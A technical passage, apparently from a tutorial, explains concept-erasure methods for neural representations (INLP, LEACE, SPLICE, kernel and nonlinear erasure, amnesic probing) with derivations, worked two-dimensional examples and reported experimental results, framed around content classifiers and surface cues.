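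The weight vector of a good classifier usually doesn't point along *δ* because it also depends on the variation within each class. A classifier gains accuracy by putting weight on directions with little random variation, even if the class means differ only slightly there. The two vectors point the same way when the variation is equal in all directions, but neural representations typically vary far more in some directions than in others. If the angle between the vectors is 84°, a round of INLP leaves 99.5% of the difference between the means. A large angle would explain why one round lowered gender accuracy on the biographies by only 0.3 points.

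In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues took the large number of INLP rounds as evidence that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. Two years later, they acknowledged that the R-LACE results undermine that reading, because removing one well-chosen direction was enough. They also proved that with squared error, the first direction INLP removes is generally not the best one. INLP is optimal for some other objectives, including maximising the covariance between the predictor's output and the label. In that case, the predictor's weights give the direction that needs removing.

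The number of INLP rounds is therefore a poor measure of how many dimensions a concept occupies. After Shah and colleagues deleted each original probe's direction, new probes reached 87% accuracy. This shows that the probe's weights were the wrong direction to delete, but not that erasing a harm category takes several directions, since one is always enough for a concept with two classes.

### The condition for linear guardedness

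That last claim follows from a theorem by Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*. They prove that three statements about a representation *x* and a concept label *z* are equivalent:

- The concept is linearly guarded.
- Every class has the same mean, so E[x | z = k] = E[x] for each class *k*.
- Every coordinate of *x* has zero covariance with *z*, so Cov(x, z) = 0.

With two classes, *z* can be a single number. With more, it is a list with a 1 for the input's class and a 0 for every other class.

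A concept is linearly guarded if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor. A loss ℓ(*s*, *k*), for giving score *s* to an input of class *k*, is convex in *s* if the loss at the average of two scores is never more than the average of their losses. Log loss and squared error are both convex. The original definition in the INLP paper used accuracy, which is not a convex loss, so the two definitions can disagree.

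To prove that equal means imply guardedness, take any linear score s(x) = w·x + b and split its expected loss by class:

E[ℓ(s(x), z)] = Σₖ P(z = k) · E[ℓ(s(x), k) | z = k].

Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. Applied within each class, it gives

E[ℓ(s(x), k) | z = k] ≥ ℓ(E[s(x) | z = k], k).

Because the score is linear, its average over a class is its value at the class mean, w·E[x | z = k] + b. All the class means equal E[x] by assumption, so this value is the same number c = w·E[x] + b for every class. Hence

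E[ℓ(s(x), z)] ≥ Σₖ P(z = k) · ℓ(c, k) = E[ℓ(c, z)].

The right-hand side is the expected loss of a predictor that gives every input the score *c*. So for every linear predictor, some constant predictor does at least as well. The same proof works when the predictor computes one score per class.

The converse follows from differentiating the expected loss. Let *z* be 0 or 1, let *p* be the probability that z = 1, and use log loss. If the best linear predictor is a constant, its weights *w* are zero, and the derivative of the expected loss with respect to *w* must be zero there. That derivative is E[(p − z)x], which equals −Cov(x, z), so the covariance is zero. The class means are therefore equal, because Cov(x, z) = p(E[x | z = 1] − E[x]).

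The theorem gives the number of directions an edit has to remove. Two classes have one difference between their means, so removing one direction is enough, and mean projection does this. With *k* classes, at most *k* − 1 of the differences are independent, so an edit has to remove at most *k* − 1 directions. When Belrose and colleagues tested this on 18 part-of-speech tags in BERT's vectors, their method removed 17 directions. INLP had removed 360 after 20 rounds, but a linear classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one.

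Belrose and colleagues also show that a concept is guarded exactly when every linear score has the same average in each class. So if an engineer erases the command form from a content classifier's representations, any linear head will give commands and questions the same average harm score. The share of commands that crosses the threshold can still differ from the share of questions that does.

### Deriving LEACE

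By the theorem, an edit r(x) = Qx + c guards the concept if and only if QΣ_xz = 0, where Σ_xz is the covariance between *x* and *z*. Many matrices Q meet this condition, including the zero matrix, which erases everything. *LEACE*, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the edit that meets the condition with the smallest mean squared change, E‖r(x) − x‖².

To derive it, suppose first that *x* has mean zero. The coordinates of *x* are usually correlated and have different variances, which complicates the minimisation. *Whitening* removes both complications. Let Σ_xx be the covariance matrix of *x*, let W = Σ_xx^(−1/2), and let u = Wx. The coordinates of *u* are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. (If *x* doesn't vary in some direction, *W* is the pseudoinverse of the square root of Σ_xx, and the argument still works for the directions in which it does vary.)

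The axes of the whitened space can be rotated so that the first *m* span the column space of WΣ_xz. *u* covaries with the concept only along these *m* axes. Let *P* be the orthogonal projection onto them.

Each original coordinate is a weighted sum of whitened ones, xᵢ = Σⱼ W⁺ᵢⱼuⱼ. Write the edited coordinate as another weighted sum, x′ᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼuⱼ. Because the whitened coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the mean squared change has no cross terms:

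E[(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²] = Σⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − W⁺ᵢⱼ)².

Guarding the concept requires Aᵢⱼ = 0 for the first *m* values of *j*. The other weights are free, and leaving them unchanged, with Aᵢⱼ = W⁺ᵢⱼ, makes their terms zero. The edited vector is therefore W⁺(I − P)Wx, or x − W⁺PWx. If the mean isn't zero, the same argument applies to x − E[x], which gives the LEACE formula:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[x]).

The LEACE formula centres the vector, whitens it, keeps the part that covaries with the concept, undoes the whitening and subtracts the result from the original vector. The edit minimises the change in every coordinate separately, so it is still optimal if some coordinates are weighted more heavily than others.

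In the two-dimensional example, label the classes z = 1 and z = −1. The covariance between *x* and *z* is then (1, 0). The covariance matrix of all the vectors combines the variation within classes with the difference between them, which adds 1 to the variance of the first coordinate:

Σ_xx = [[2, 0.6], [0.6, 1]].

The whitening matrix is approximately [[0.755, −0.199], [−0.199, 1.086]], so the direction that covaries with the concept becomes (0.755, −0.199). LEACE removes the component along this direction. Undoing the whitening turns that direction back into (1, 0) and turns the perpendicular direction, (0.199, 0.755), into a multiple of (0.6, 1). Every point therefore moves parallel to the first axis until it reaches the line through (0.6, 1):

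r(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, x₂) − (x₁ − 0.6x₂)(1, 0) = (0.6x₂, x₂).

For instance, (2, 1) moves to (0.6, 1). The edited vector depends only on x₂, which has the same distribution in both classes, so accuracy is 50% after one step. The mean squared change is E[(x₁ − 0.6x₂)²] = 2 − 0.72 + 0.36 = 1.64. Mean projection sets x₁ to zero, which gives a mean squared change of E[x₁²] = 2. LEACE changes the vectors less because it replaces x₁ with the best linear estimate of it from x₂.

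| Edit | Result for (x₁, x₂) | Best accuracy afterwards | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | component along (0.6, 1) | 66.1% | 1.21 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 50% | 3.00 |
| Mean projection | (0, x₂) | 50% | 2.00 |
| LEACE | (0.6x₂, x₂) | 50% | 1.64 |

An orthogonal projection moves each point at a right angle to the surface it lands on. LEACE is in general an *oblique* projection, which moves points at a slant. Although a right angle gives the shortest path to any given surface, guarding a concept restricts the direction in which points must move and leaves the choice of surface open. LEACE uses the surface that keeps the change small.

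In this example, LEACE and one round of INLP move the points onto the same line. INLP moves them by the shortest path, along (1, −0.6), but the class means end up at different places on the line, so the concept stays readable. LEACE moves them along (1, 0), the direction that separates the means, and both means end up at the origin.

For any two-class concept, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − [w·(x − E[x]) / (w·δ)] δ, with w = Σ_xx⁺δ.

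Here *w* is the weight vector of the least-squares classifier. LEACE uses these weights to estimate how much of the concept a vector contains, and subtracts that amount along the difference between the means. INLP uses a classifier's weights for both steps, and mean projection uses the difference between the means for both.

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on BERT vectors of biographies. After LEACE removed one direction, a new classifier predicted gender no better than chance. R-LACE came close to the same result, but LEACE was about 100 times faster because it only needs means and covariances. An existing profession classifier's accuracy dropped from 79.3% to 77.3% on the edited vectors, and refitting the classifier raised its accuracy to 78.1%.

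LEACE can edit an input without its label. If the labels are known, as in an annotated test set, *Oracle LEACE* can make a smaller edit. It predicts *x* from *z* by linear regression and subtracts the predicted deviation from the mean. In the example, it subtracts (1, 0) from one class and adds it to the other, for a mean squared change of 1. It can only be used to analyse labelled data.

### Erasing a concept from every layer

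Erasing a concept at one layer of a deep network may not keep it out of later layers. These layers are nonlinear, so they may recover the concept from information that no linear classifier could use and make it linearly readable again. *Concept scrubbing*, also introduced by Belrose and colleagues, applies LEACE at every layer.

Concept scrubbing fits a LEACE edit at each layer in order, because an edit at one layer changes the vectors that reach the next, so edits fitted on the unedited network wouldn't work reliably. It fits LEACE to the vectors entering the first layer, edits them, and runs the first layer on the edited vectors. It then fits a new LEACE edit to the output and continues to the last layer. Saving the intermediate vectors took up to 500 gigabytes in the experiments. Recomputing them saves that space, but the computation then grows with the square of the number of layers.

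Belrose and colleagues say that INLP can't be used this way, because removing so many directions at several layers makes a language model output gibberish. LEACE's weakness is that its oblique projection can lengthen vectors, as when (0, 1) becomes (0.6, 1) in the two-dimensional example. Over many layers, the vectors sometimes grew too large for the computer to handle. The remedy is to mix the LEACE matrix with the orthogonal projection that removes the same directions, in proportions that keep the total variance from rising. Both matrices send Σ_xz to zero, so any mixture of them does too, and the concept remains guarded.

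The main experiment scrubbed part-of-speech information from seven language models in the LLaMA and Pythia families. For each family, the team fitted the edits on about 4 million tokens and measured how well the models predicted another 4 million, in bits per byte of text (lower is better). Scrubbing raised LLaMA 7B's score from 0.69 to 1.73. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69, so the number of directions removed doesn't by itself explain the worse predictions.

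The size of the effect depends on the erasure method. With spectral attribute removal, which extends mean projection to more than two classes, the loss for LLaMA 7B rose to 3.24 bits. This method makes the same concept unreadable but changes the vectors more, and Belrose and colleagues attribute the difference in loss to collateral damage.

LEACE probably also does some damage beyond the concept it erases. In three of the four Pythia models, the loss after scrubbing with LEACE was between 2.79 and 3.57 bits. A predictor that uses only token frequencies would have a lower loss, 2.66 bits. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still be able to use token frequencies, so the edits seem to have disrupted other processing as well. This makes it harder to infer from such an experiment how much a network uses a concept.

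### Preserving information for the main task

LEACE minimises the overall change in the vectors without taking into account the task they will be used for. If the erased concept is strongly correlated with that task, even a small edit may weaken information useful for it. For example, if most of the toxic comments in a toxicity classifier's training data are in one language, erasing language may also weaken the signal for toxicity.

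Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second constraint to deal with this. Let *y* be the label for the main task. Their method, SPLICE, finds the matrix *Q* with the smallest mean squared change such that

QΣ_xz = 0 and QΣ_xy = Σ_xy.

The first equation guards the concept, and the second keeps the covariance between the representation and the task label exactly as it was. For vectors with mean zero, the solution is

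Q = W⁺V(UᵀV)⁻¹UᵀW.

*W* is the whitening matrix, as before. The columns of *U* are an orthonormal basis (perpendicular vectors of length 1) for the whitened directions that don't covary with the concept. The columns of *V* are an orthonormal basis for the directions the edit should keep, which are those of WΣ_xy and those perpendicular to both WΣ_xy and WΣ_xz. The concept's directions are perpendicular to *U*, so multiplying by Uᵀ removes them. Anything in the span of *V* is unchanged, since V(UᵀV)⁻¹UᵀV = V. If *V* and *U* span the same space, the formula reduces to LEACE. No solution exists if the concept and the task covary with the representation in the same direction, because the edit can't both remove that direction and keep it.

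Suppose that in the two-dimensional example the task label has covariance (0.5, 0.5) with the representation. SPLICE must send (1, 0) to zero and leave (0.5, 0.5) unchanged, so it maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₂). The mean squared change is 1.8, compared with 1.64 for LEACE. For a content classifier with a fixed head of weights (1, 1), the covariance between its score and the task label is 1 before any edit, still 1 after SPLICE, 0.8 after LEACE and 0.5 after mean projection.

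The advantage disappears if an engineer refits the head without a penalty on large weights. After mean projection, LEACE or SPLICE, the vectors in the example become (0, x₂), (0.6x₂, x₂) or (x₂, x₂), which all depend only on x₂. A new head can produce the same scores from any of them by rescaling its weights. Holstege and colleagues prove this in general for projections that remove the same directions, provided that the training loss has a unique minimum. The choice of projection matters when the head stays fixed, or when refitting includes a penalty, as it usually does. With a penalty, a head can make better use of a signal that keeps its full size, because it needs smaller weights.

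The SPLICE paper tested the method on toxic and non-toxic comments in English, German and French. The task was to detect toxicity, and the concept to erase was language. The experiment varied how often the English comments in the training data were toxic, and used test data in which language and toxicity were unrelated. After each erasure, the head was refitted with a penalty. As the correlation between language and toxicity in the training data grew stronger, SPLICE outperformed LEACE and spectral attribute removal in both overall accuracy and accuracy on the worst combination of language and label.

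A second test kept the language models fixed. It used prompts about people in various professions and measured how strongly a profession's gender stereotype and its factual gender, as in "waitress", affected the odds that the model would continue with "he" rather than "she". The edit was supposed to remove the stereotype and preserve factual gender. For Llama 2 7B, a one-point increase in the stereotype score multiplied the odds by 3.59 before any edit, by 0.85 after LEACE and by 0.79 after SPLICE, where 1 would mean no effect. For factual gender, the multiplier was 15.71 before any edit, 12.14 after LEACE and 24.27 after SPLICE.

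So SPLICE preserved the covariance but not the model's behaviour, since factual gender had a larger effect than before the edit. In Llama 3 8B, SPLICE instead reduced this effect from 19.02 to 13.43, although LEACE reduced it further, to 7.68. Holstege and colleagues say they have no theory of when SPLICE should outperform LEACE. They also warn that SPLICE prioritises preserving the covariance over keeping the edit small, so it can distort the vectors, and that it sometimes fails in a network's middle layers, where many probes for harmful requests operate.

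## What remains readable after linear erasure

Linear erasure gives every class the same average vector, but the classes can still differ in other ways. For example, take four equally likely points, (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and let the concept be whether the two signs agree. The four remarks about the drowning man had these same positions, and a remark was a threat when its signs agreed. The points whose signs agree average to (0, 0), and so do the other two. By the LEACE theorem, the concept is already linearly guarded, so LEACE returns all four points unchanged.

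As with the remarks, a nonlinear classifier can still recover the concept by multiplying the coordinates. This is *nonlinear leakage*. A linear classifier can also recover it if the sign of the first coordinate is known. If the first coordinate is positive, the signs agree exactly when the second is positive, and if it is negative, the rule is reversed. This is *conditional leakage*, where the vectors reveal the concept within groups of inputs that share some other known property.

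Conditional leakage can occur without nonlinear leakage. If an engineer deletes the first coordinate, the second is positive half the time in both classes, so no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can predict agreement from it. But anyone who learns the sign of the first coordinate from another source can still work out whether the signs agree.

### A concept stored in the size of a score

For the same four points, the score x₁ − x₂ is 0 if the signs agree and 2 or −2 if they don't. The concept depends on the size of the score, not its sign.

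In a 2026 interpretability puzzle, a small text classifier stored one concept in a form that a nonlinear probe could read but a linear probe could not. The classifier detects eight properties of short texts, including whether they mention food or a country. A published solution used linear and nonlinear probes trained on one of its hidden layers, which represents each text as 64 numbers. For seven properties, both kinds of probe had AUCs of at least 0.995. For "mentions a country", the linear probe had an AUC of 0.487 and the nonlinear probe had an AUC of 0.987.

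The network encoded country on the same axis as food. The sign of the score on this axis indicated whether a text mentioned food, and texts that mentioned a country had scores near zero. The squared score alone predicted country with an AUC of 0.976. All four combinations of food and country were about equally common, so the network wasn't relying on a correlation between them. Erasing country with LEACE would barely change these vectors, while deleting the food axis would probably remove much of the country information too.

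The solution also describes a similar network trained with a penalty whenever a linear classifier could read country from two of its coordinates. The linear AUC fell to 0.519, but a nonlinear probe still reached 0.974. The penalty had changed how the network stored country without removing it.

### Erasing what nonlinear classifiers can read

One way to extend erasure is to apply a linear method to nonlinear features of the vectors. A *kernel* is a function κ(x, x′) that equals the dot product of the feature lists of x and x′. For vectors with two coordinates, the kernel (1 + x·x′)² corresponds to six features, one of which is √2·x₁x₂. In the four-point example, this feature is √2 in one class and −√2 in the other, so a linear method applied to the features can find and remove it.

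*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) applies the R-LACE game to kernel features. The edited features must then be converted back into an ordinary vector, which may not be possible exactly. For example, if the edit changes the product feature of the point (1, 1) to 0 but leaves both coordinates at 1, no point matches the result. The team therefore trained a network to produce vectors whose features are close to the edited ones.

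The method kept some classifiers from recovering gender from word vectors, but not others. Before any edit, classifiers could predict whether a GloVe vector belonged to a male- or female-associated word with over 99% accuracy. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, a classifier with the same kernel and settings averaged 59%, but one with different settings reached 98%. A new neural network with one hidden layer reached 97% after erasure with any of the kernels, including the linear one, so nonlinear classifiers can also recover gender from ordinary word vectors after linear erasure. Most other information survived. On biographies, erasure with a Gaussian kernel lowered a profession classifier's accuracy from 76.9% to 74.2%.

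Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2025), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, explain why the protection doesn't transfer. Kernel erasure blocks linear classifiers on one set of features, but an attacker can compute other features from the edited vectors. Obliviator instead tries to make the edited vectors statistically independent of the concept. It measures dependence with the *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC), the sum of the squared covariances between the kernel features of one variable and those of another. With *n* examples, the estimate is

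HSIC = trace(KHLH) / n²,

where *K* and *L* contain the kernel values for every pair of examples, and *H* subtracts the means. For the four points, with the concept labelled +1 and −1, HSIC is 0 if *K* uses plain dot products and 2 if it uses the kernel (1 + x·x′)². For some kernels, including the Gaussian one, HSIC is zero only when the two variables are independent.

Erasing everything would also make HSIC zero, so the objective rewards the encoder for keeping other information. Let *v* be the encoder's output, *z* the concept, *y* the label for the main task, *x* the original vector and *x*′ the input to the current round. The encoder minimises

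HSIC(v, z) − a·HSIC(v, y) − b·HSIC(v, x) − c·HSIC(v, x′),

where *a*, *b* and *c* set the priorities. After each round, Obliviator selects functions of *v* that covary with the information to be kept but not with the concept, and uses them as the input to the next round. Akbari and colleagues report better task performance than earlier methods at every level of erasure. They also found that erasure cost less on vectors from more capable language models, which separate concepts better.

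Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, point out that Obliviator can change the number of coordinates, in which case the edited vector can't be put back into the original model. A content classifier with a fixed head would have the same problem. Their own method keeps the number of coordinates and tries to avoid producing vectors unlike those of real inputs. Each round works as follows:

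1. Take a nonlinear probe for the concept and compute, for each vector, the direction in which its prediction changes fastest. The probe is retrained from scratch every eight rounds because an edit can expose information that the old probe didn't use.
2. Find the nearest unedited vectors and the directions in which they vary most.
3. Keep only the part of the probe's direction that lies along those directions, and give more weight to the ones with more variation.
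4. Reduce the vector's component along the result, moving the vector by at most a set fraction of its average distance to those neighbours.

MANCE++, the strongest version, first applies LEACE and then removes up to two directions in which the classes' covariances differ most. This targets the kind of leakage in the four-point example, where the covariance between the coordinates is +1 in one class and −1 in the other. Removing two directions would leave nothing of those two-dimensional points, but it removes little from a vector with thousands of coordinates.

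To measure leakage, the team trained a new probe for the concept on the edited vectors and tested it on held-out data. To measure damage, they did the same for concepts that should have survived. They used 13 language models with three concepts each, and 40 attributes of face images at two limits on acceptable damage. They report that their method leaked less than Obliviator when both had the same limit on damage. This result covers only the probes they tried, and a different kind of classifier might recover more, as happened with kernel erasure.

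*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes the conditions for perfect erasure. An encoder *e* maps a vector *x* to an erased vector *e(x)*, and a decoder *d* reconstructs *x* from *e(x)* and the concept label *z*. If the reconstruction is perfect (*d(e(x), z) = x*) and *e(x)* is independent of *z*, no classifier can predict the concept from *e(x)*, and all other information survives.

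In the four-point example, the label z is +1 when the signs of x₁ and x₂ agree and −1 when they disagree. The encoder can keep only x₁, and the decoder can return (x₁, z·x₁). The same model can also change the concept, since decoding (1, 1) with the opposite label gives (1, −1). But an encoder that keeps x₂ works equally well and would turn (1, 1) into (−1, 1). The paper rules out this ambiguity by assuming that the information unrelated to the concept has no such symmetry. Perfect erasure still permits conditional leakage, because anyone who knows x₁ and the sign of x₂ can tell whether the signs agree.

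### Leakage within groups

Conditional leakage matters for content classifiers because surface cues correlate with harm. Suppose 80% of commands in the training data are harmful but only 20% of questions are, and an engineer erases the command form. Take a linear harm score that averages g₁ on harmful prompts and g₀ on harmless ones, whatever their form. It averages 0.8g₁ + 0.2g₀ on commands and 0.2g₁ + 0.8g₀ on questions. Linear guardedness makes these averages equal, so

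0.6(g₁ − g₀) = 0,

and the score has the same average on harmful and harmless prompts. A linear score with different averages for harmful and harmless prompts must therefore also depend on the command form among prompts with the same harm label. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove this for any two-class task and two-class concept that are correlated. SPLICE can't avoid the conflict either, because it deliberately preserves the covariance with the task.

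Because of this dependence, erasing a surface cue can make it harder to detect the harmful inputs that contain it. If harmful prompts score *d* higher than harmless ones of the same form, commands must score 0.6*d* lower than questions with the same harm label. If *d* = 3 and the scores in each group are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, this shift lowers the AUC for harmful commands against harmless questions from Φ(3/√2) = 0.98 to Φ(1.2/√2) = 0.80.

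He and colleagues observed the effect in medical images. They used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand and encoded them with RAD-DINO, an image encoder trained on X-rays. They then used LEACE to erase the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat a collapsed lung, and tested how well a linear classifier could detect collapsed lungs. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 also showed a collapsed lung. The classifier's AUC for separating treated collapsed lungs from images with neither a tube nor a collapsed lung fell from 0.949 to 0.614. For untreated collapsed lungs, it fell only from 0.886 to 0.808.

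The edited vectors passed two common audits. A linear probe for the chest tube, trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE, had an AUC of exactly 0.5. On new patients, an attacker with only the edited vectors had an AUC of 0.804, below the 0.886 that the diagnosis alone would give. But when the attacker also knew the diagnosis and had to detect the tube among patients who shared it, the AUC was still 0.771, compared with 0.870 before erasure.

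He and colleagues also proposed TC-LEACE, a variant that equalises the class means within each diagnosis group but preserves the overall correlation with the diagnosis. It removes at most two directions. In the four-point example, with points grouped by the sign of x₁, it would delete x₂ and leave nothing that reveals agreement.

| AUC on new patients | No edit | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
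| Chest tube within diagnosis groups, best attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Chest tube within diagnosis groups, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

LEACE made the linear classifier much worse at detecting collapsed lungs but hardly affected the neural network. TC-LEACE avoided most of this drop in performance and left chest tubes about as easy to detect as LEACE did.

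A second experiment tested four general-purpose image encoders on 85 pairs of attributes in face photographs, such as smiling and high cheekbones. After LEACE, average AUC within groups ranged from 0.860 to 0.900 across the encoders. Most of this was nonlinear leakage, since a neural network reached 0.863 to 0.903 without knowing the group. With vectors from CLIP, one of the encoders, a linear attacker that knew the group reached only 0.579.

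The linear figure may underestimate conditional leakage, because the attacker had to use the same direction in both groups. In the four-point example, such an attacker would rank one group perfectly and the other in reverse order, giving an average AUC of 0.5. Both experiments also used images, so the size of the effect may differ for text.

Some edits can increase conditional leakage. He and colleagues tested a method that, like Oracle LEACE, uses each example's concept label to subtract the overall difference between the classes. Within diagnosis groups, a neural network's AUC for the chest tube rose from 0.877 to 0.944. Part of the overall difference comes from the diagnosis, so subtracting all of it can overcorrect within a diagnosis group. For example, if the classes differ by 1 overall but by only 0.2 among patients with the same diagnosis, the edit leaves a difference of −0.8 in that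 group.

### Leakage on new data

Even the linear guarantee applies only to the data used to fit the eraser. LEACE equalises the class means in that sample, but the sample means differ from the true means by chance, so the class means usually still differ slightly in new data.

He and colleagues estimate how large it is. Suppose the eraser is fitted on *n* vectors with *d* coordinates, and a share *p* of them have the concept. For a strong concept, after whitening, the squared length of the remaining difference between the class means is roughly

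(d − 1) / (n·p·(1 − p)).

The difference that remains after erasure isn't larger for a stronger concept. With 4,096 coordinates and 20,000 prompts, half of them commands, the squared length of this difference is 4,095/5,000 = 0.82. If the classes are normally distributed, a linear score along it would have an AUC of Φ(√(0.82/2)) ≈ 0.74. A real attacker would do worse because it has to estimate the direction from its own data. In the experiment with faces, linear attackers reached AUCs of 0.538 to 0.554 on new images.

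A probe trained on the data used to fit the eraser can't detect this leakage, even when tested on held-out data. The class means are equal in that training data, so logistic regression sets the probe's weights to zero, and its AUC is 0.5 on any test set. To measure what an attacker could learn, researchers need to fit the eraser on one set, train a new probe on a second and test it on a third.

### What a classifier's output can reveal

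Engineers erase a surface cue from a content classifier's representations mainly so that its verdicts won't depend on the cue. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) studies when erasure ensures this. A log-linear model is a logistic regression or its multiclass extension, softmax regression.

They prove a bound for classifiers with two possible outputs. Suppose the concept is present in half of the inputs, and no linear classifier can identify it with accuracy more than *ε* above guessing. Then any linear classifier flags inputs with the concept and inputs without it at rates that differ by at most 2*ε*. For example, if no linear classifier can tell commands from questions with more than 51% accuracy, any linear harm classifier on the same vectors flags the two at rates within 2 percentage points of each other. The bound holds because the harm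 classifier is itself linear, so its output can't identify commands more accurately than the best linear classifier can.

LEACE doesn't guarantee the low accuracy that this bound requires. In the four-point example, the concept is linearly guarded, but the rule "x₁ + x₂ > 1" flags only (1, 1). As a predictor of whether the signs agree, the rule is right for three of the four points, 25 percentage points better than guessing. It flags half of the agreeing points and none of the disagreeing ones, a difference of 50 points, which is the largest the bound allows. Ravfogel and colleagues also prove a bound on leakage measured by log loss, but only for simplified models that can output just two probabilities. An engineer who relies on erasure to make verdicts independent of a cue should therefore measure how accurately a linear rule with a threshold can still predict the cue.

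With more than two outputs, the protection can fail completely. A softmax classifier with the weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1) gives each of the four points its own label, because choosing the highest of several linear scores is a nonlinear step. The label therefore identifies the point and shows whether its coordinates have the same sign. The same could happen with a content classifier that assigns prompts to one of several harm categories.

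Ravfogel and colleagues used R-LACE to remove gender from BERT vectors of biographies, then tested whether classifiers trained on those vectors could still reveal it. They first trained ordinary classifiers to distinguish 15 pairs of professions, and the predictions revealed little about gender. They then trained softmax classifiers to reveal gender through the labels they assigned, and 4 to 8 labels were enough to recover it almost completely. Those labels didn't correspond to professions, so this second experiment shows how much a classifier with several outputs could reveal, but not how much an ordinary one does.

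## Testing whether a classifier uses a concept it could read

A concept can be linearly readable without affecting a content classifier's output, so an accurate probe doesn't show that the classifier uses the concept. The direct test is to change only that concept in the text, for example by turning a command into a question with the same content. Some concepts, such as a writer's dialect, are hard to edit this way, so researchers often erase them from the representation instead and measure how the output changes.

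### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a procedure:

1. Train a linear probe for the concept. If it does no better than guessing, stop.
2. Erase the concept from the vectors. The original experiments used INLP.
3. Run the rest of the model on the edited vectors without retraining it, and record the drop in performance.
4. Remove the same number of randomly chosen directions from the original vectors, and record that drop too.
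5. Give the model the erased labels as extra inputs, retrain its output layer, and check whether performance recovers.

Any edit can damage a representation, so the drop in step 3 counts as evidence only if it is larger than the drop in step 4. Step 5 checks whether the edit removed much besides the concept. If the labels restore performance, the loss of the concept is enough to explain the drop.

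Elazar and colleagues applied the procedure to BERT, which represents each token as 768 numbers and predicts words from them. In the main experiment, the input included the word BERT had to predict, and BERT's accuracy was 94%.

| Property of the word | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Directions removed | Word prediction after INLP | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
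| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Starts a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Ends a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe detected phrase boundaries far better than chance, but erasing them did not hurt word prediction. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of erasure. The result for grammatical relations is weak evidence either way, because INLP removed 738 of 768 dimensions, and removing as many random dimensions did nearly as much damage to word prediction.

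Averages can also hide large differences between inputs. When BERT had to infer a hidden word, erasing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered its accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. An engineer who runs this test on a content classifier should report results separately for each kind of harm.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the experiments with more precise erasers. In these runs, INLP removed 240 to 779 directions, while LEACE removed 12 to 45.

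| Word prediction after erasing | INLP | Random, same number | LEACE | Random, same number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than erasing the concept in two of the three cases, so the test gave no evidence that BERT used those concepts. With LEACE and mean projection, erasing the concept did more damage in all three cases, and returning the labels brought accuracy back to about 97% with both methods.

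The size of the drop depends heavily on the eraser. BERT dropped 21 points when INLP erased the 12 parts of speech and 4 points when LEACE erased them. The size of a drop is therefore weak evidence of how much a model relies on a concept, even when the controls give the expected results.

### Frozen and retrained heads

After erasing a concept, an engineer can run the classifier's original head on the edited vectors to see whether its classifications change. The engineer can also train a new head on those vectors to see whether harm is still linearly readable from the representation without the concept.

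Suppose each text has a vector with two coordinates. The first, x₁, is 1 for harmful texts and −1 for harmless ones, plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation 0.5. The second, x₂, is 1 if the text contains a surface cue and −1 if it doesn't. Half of the texts are harmful, and the cue appears in 80% of the harmful texts and 20% of the harmless ones.

A head that reads only x₂ classifies 80% of texts correctly. If an engineer sets x₂ to zero and leaves x₁ alone, the frozen head's accuracy drops to 50%, while a new head that reads x₁ reaches Φ(1/0.5) = 97.7%. The old head therefore depended on the cue x₂, although it could have used x₁ instead.

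In the biography experiment by Belrose and colleagues, erasing gender with LEACE made the frozen profession classifier slightly less accurate. This drop doesn't establish that the original classifier used gender, because professions correlate with gender and LEACE can change the output of a classifier that ignores the erased concept.

### Why a perfect score can look dependent on a cue

Take a head with weights *h* and the score s(x) = h·x + b. For a concept with two classes, LEACE maps *x* to r(x) = x − a(x)δ, where a(x) is a number and *δ* is the difference between the class means. The change in the score is

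s(r(x)) − s(x) = −a(x)(h·δ).

The factor a(x) varies from input to input. The score can therefore stay the same for every input only if h·δ = 0. That product is the difference between the average score of inputs with the concept and the average score of inputs without it. If *z* is 1 or 0 and a share *p* of the inputs has the concept, then

Cov(s, z) = p(1 − p)(h·δ).

LEACE leaves a linear head's score unchanged for every input exactly when the score has zero covariance with the concept. With more than two classes, the same argument gives the condition hᵀΣ_xz = 0.

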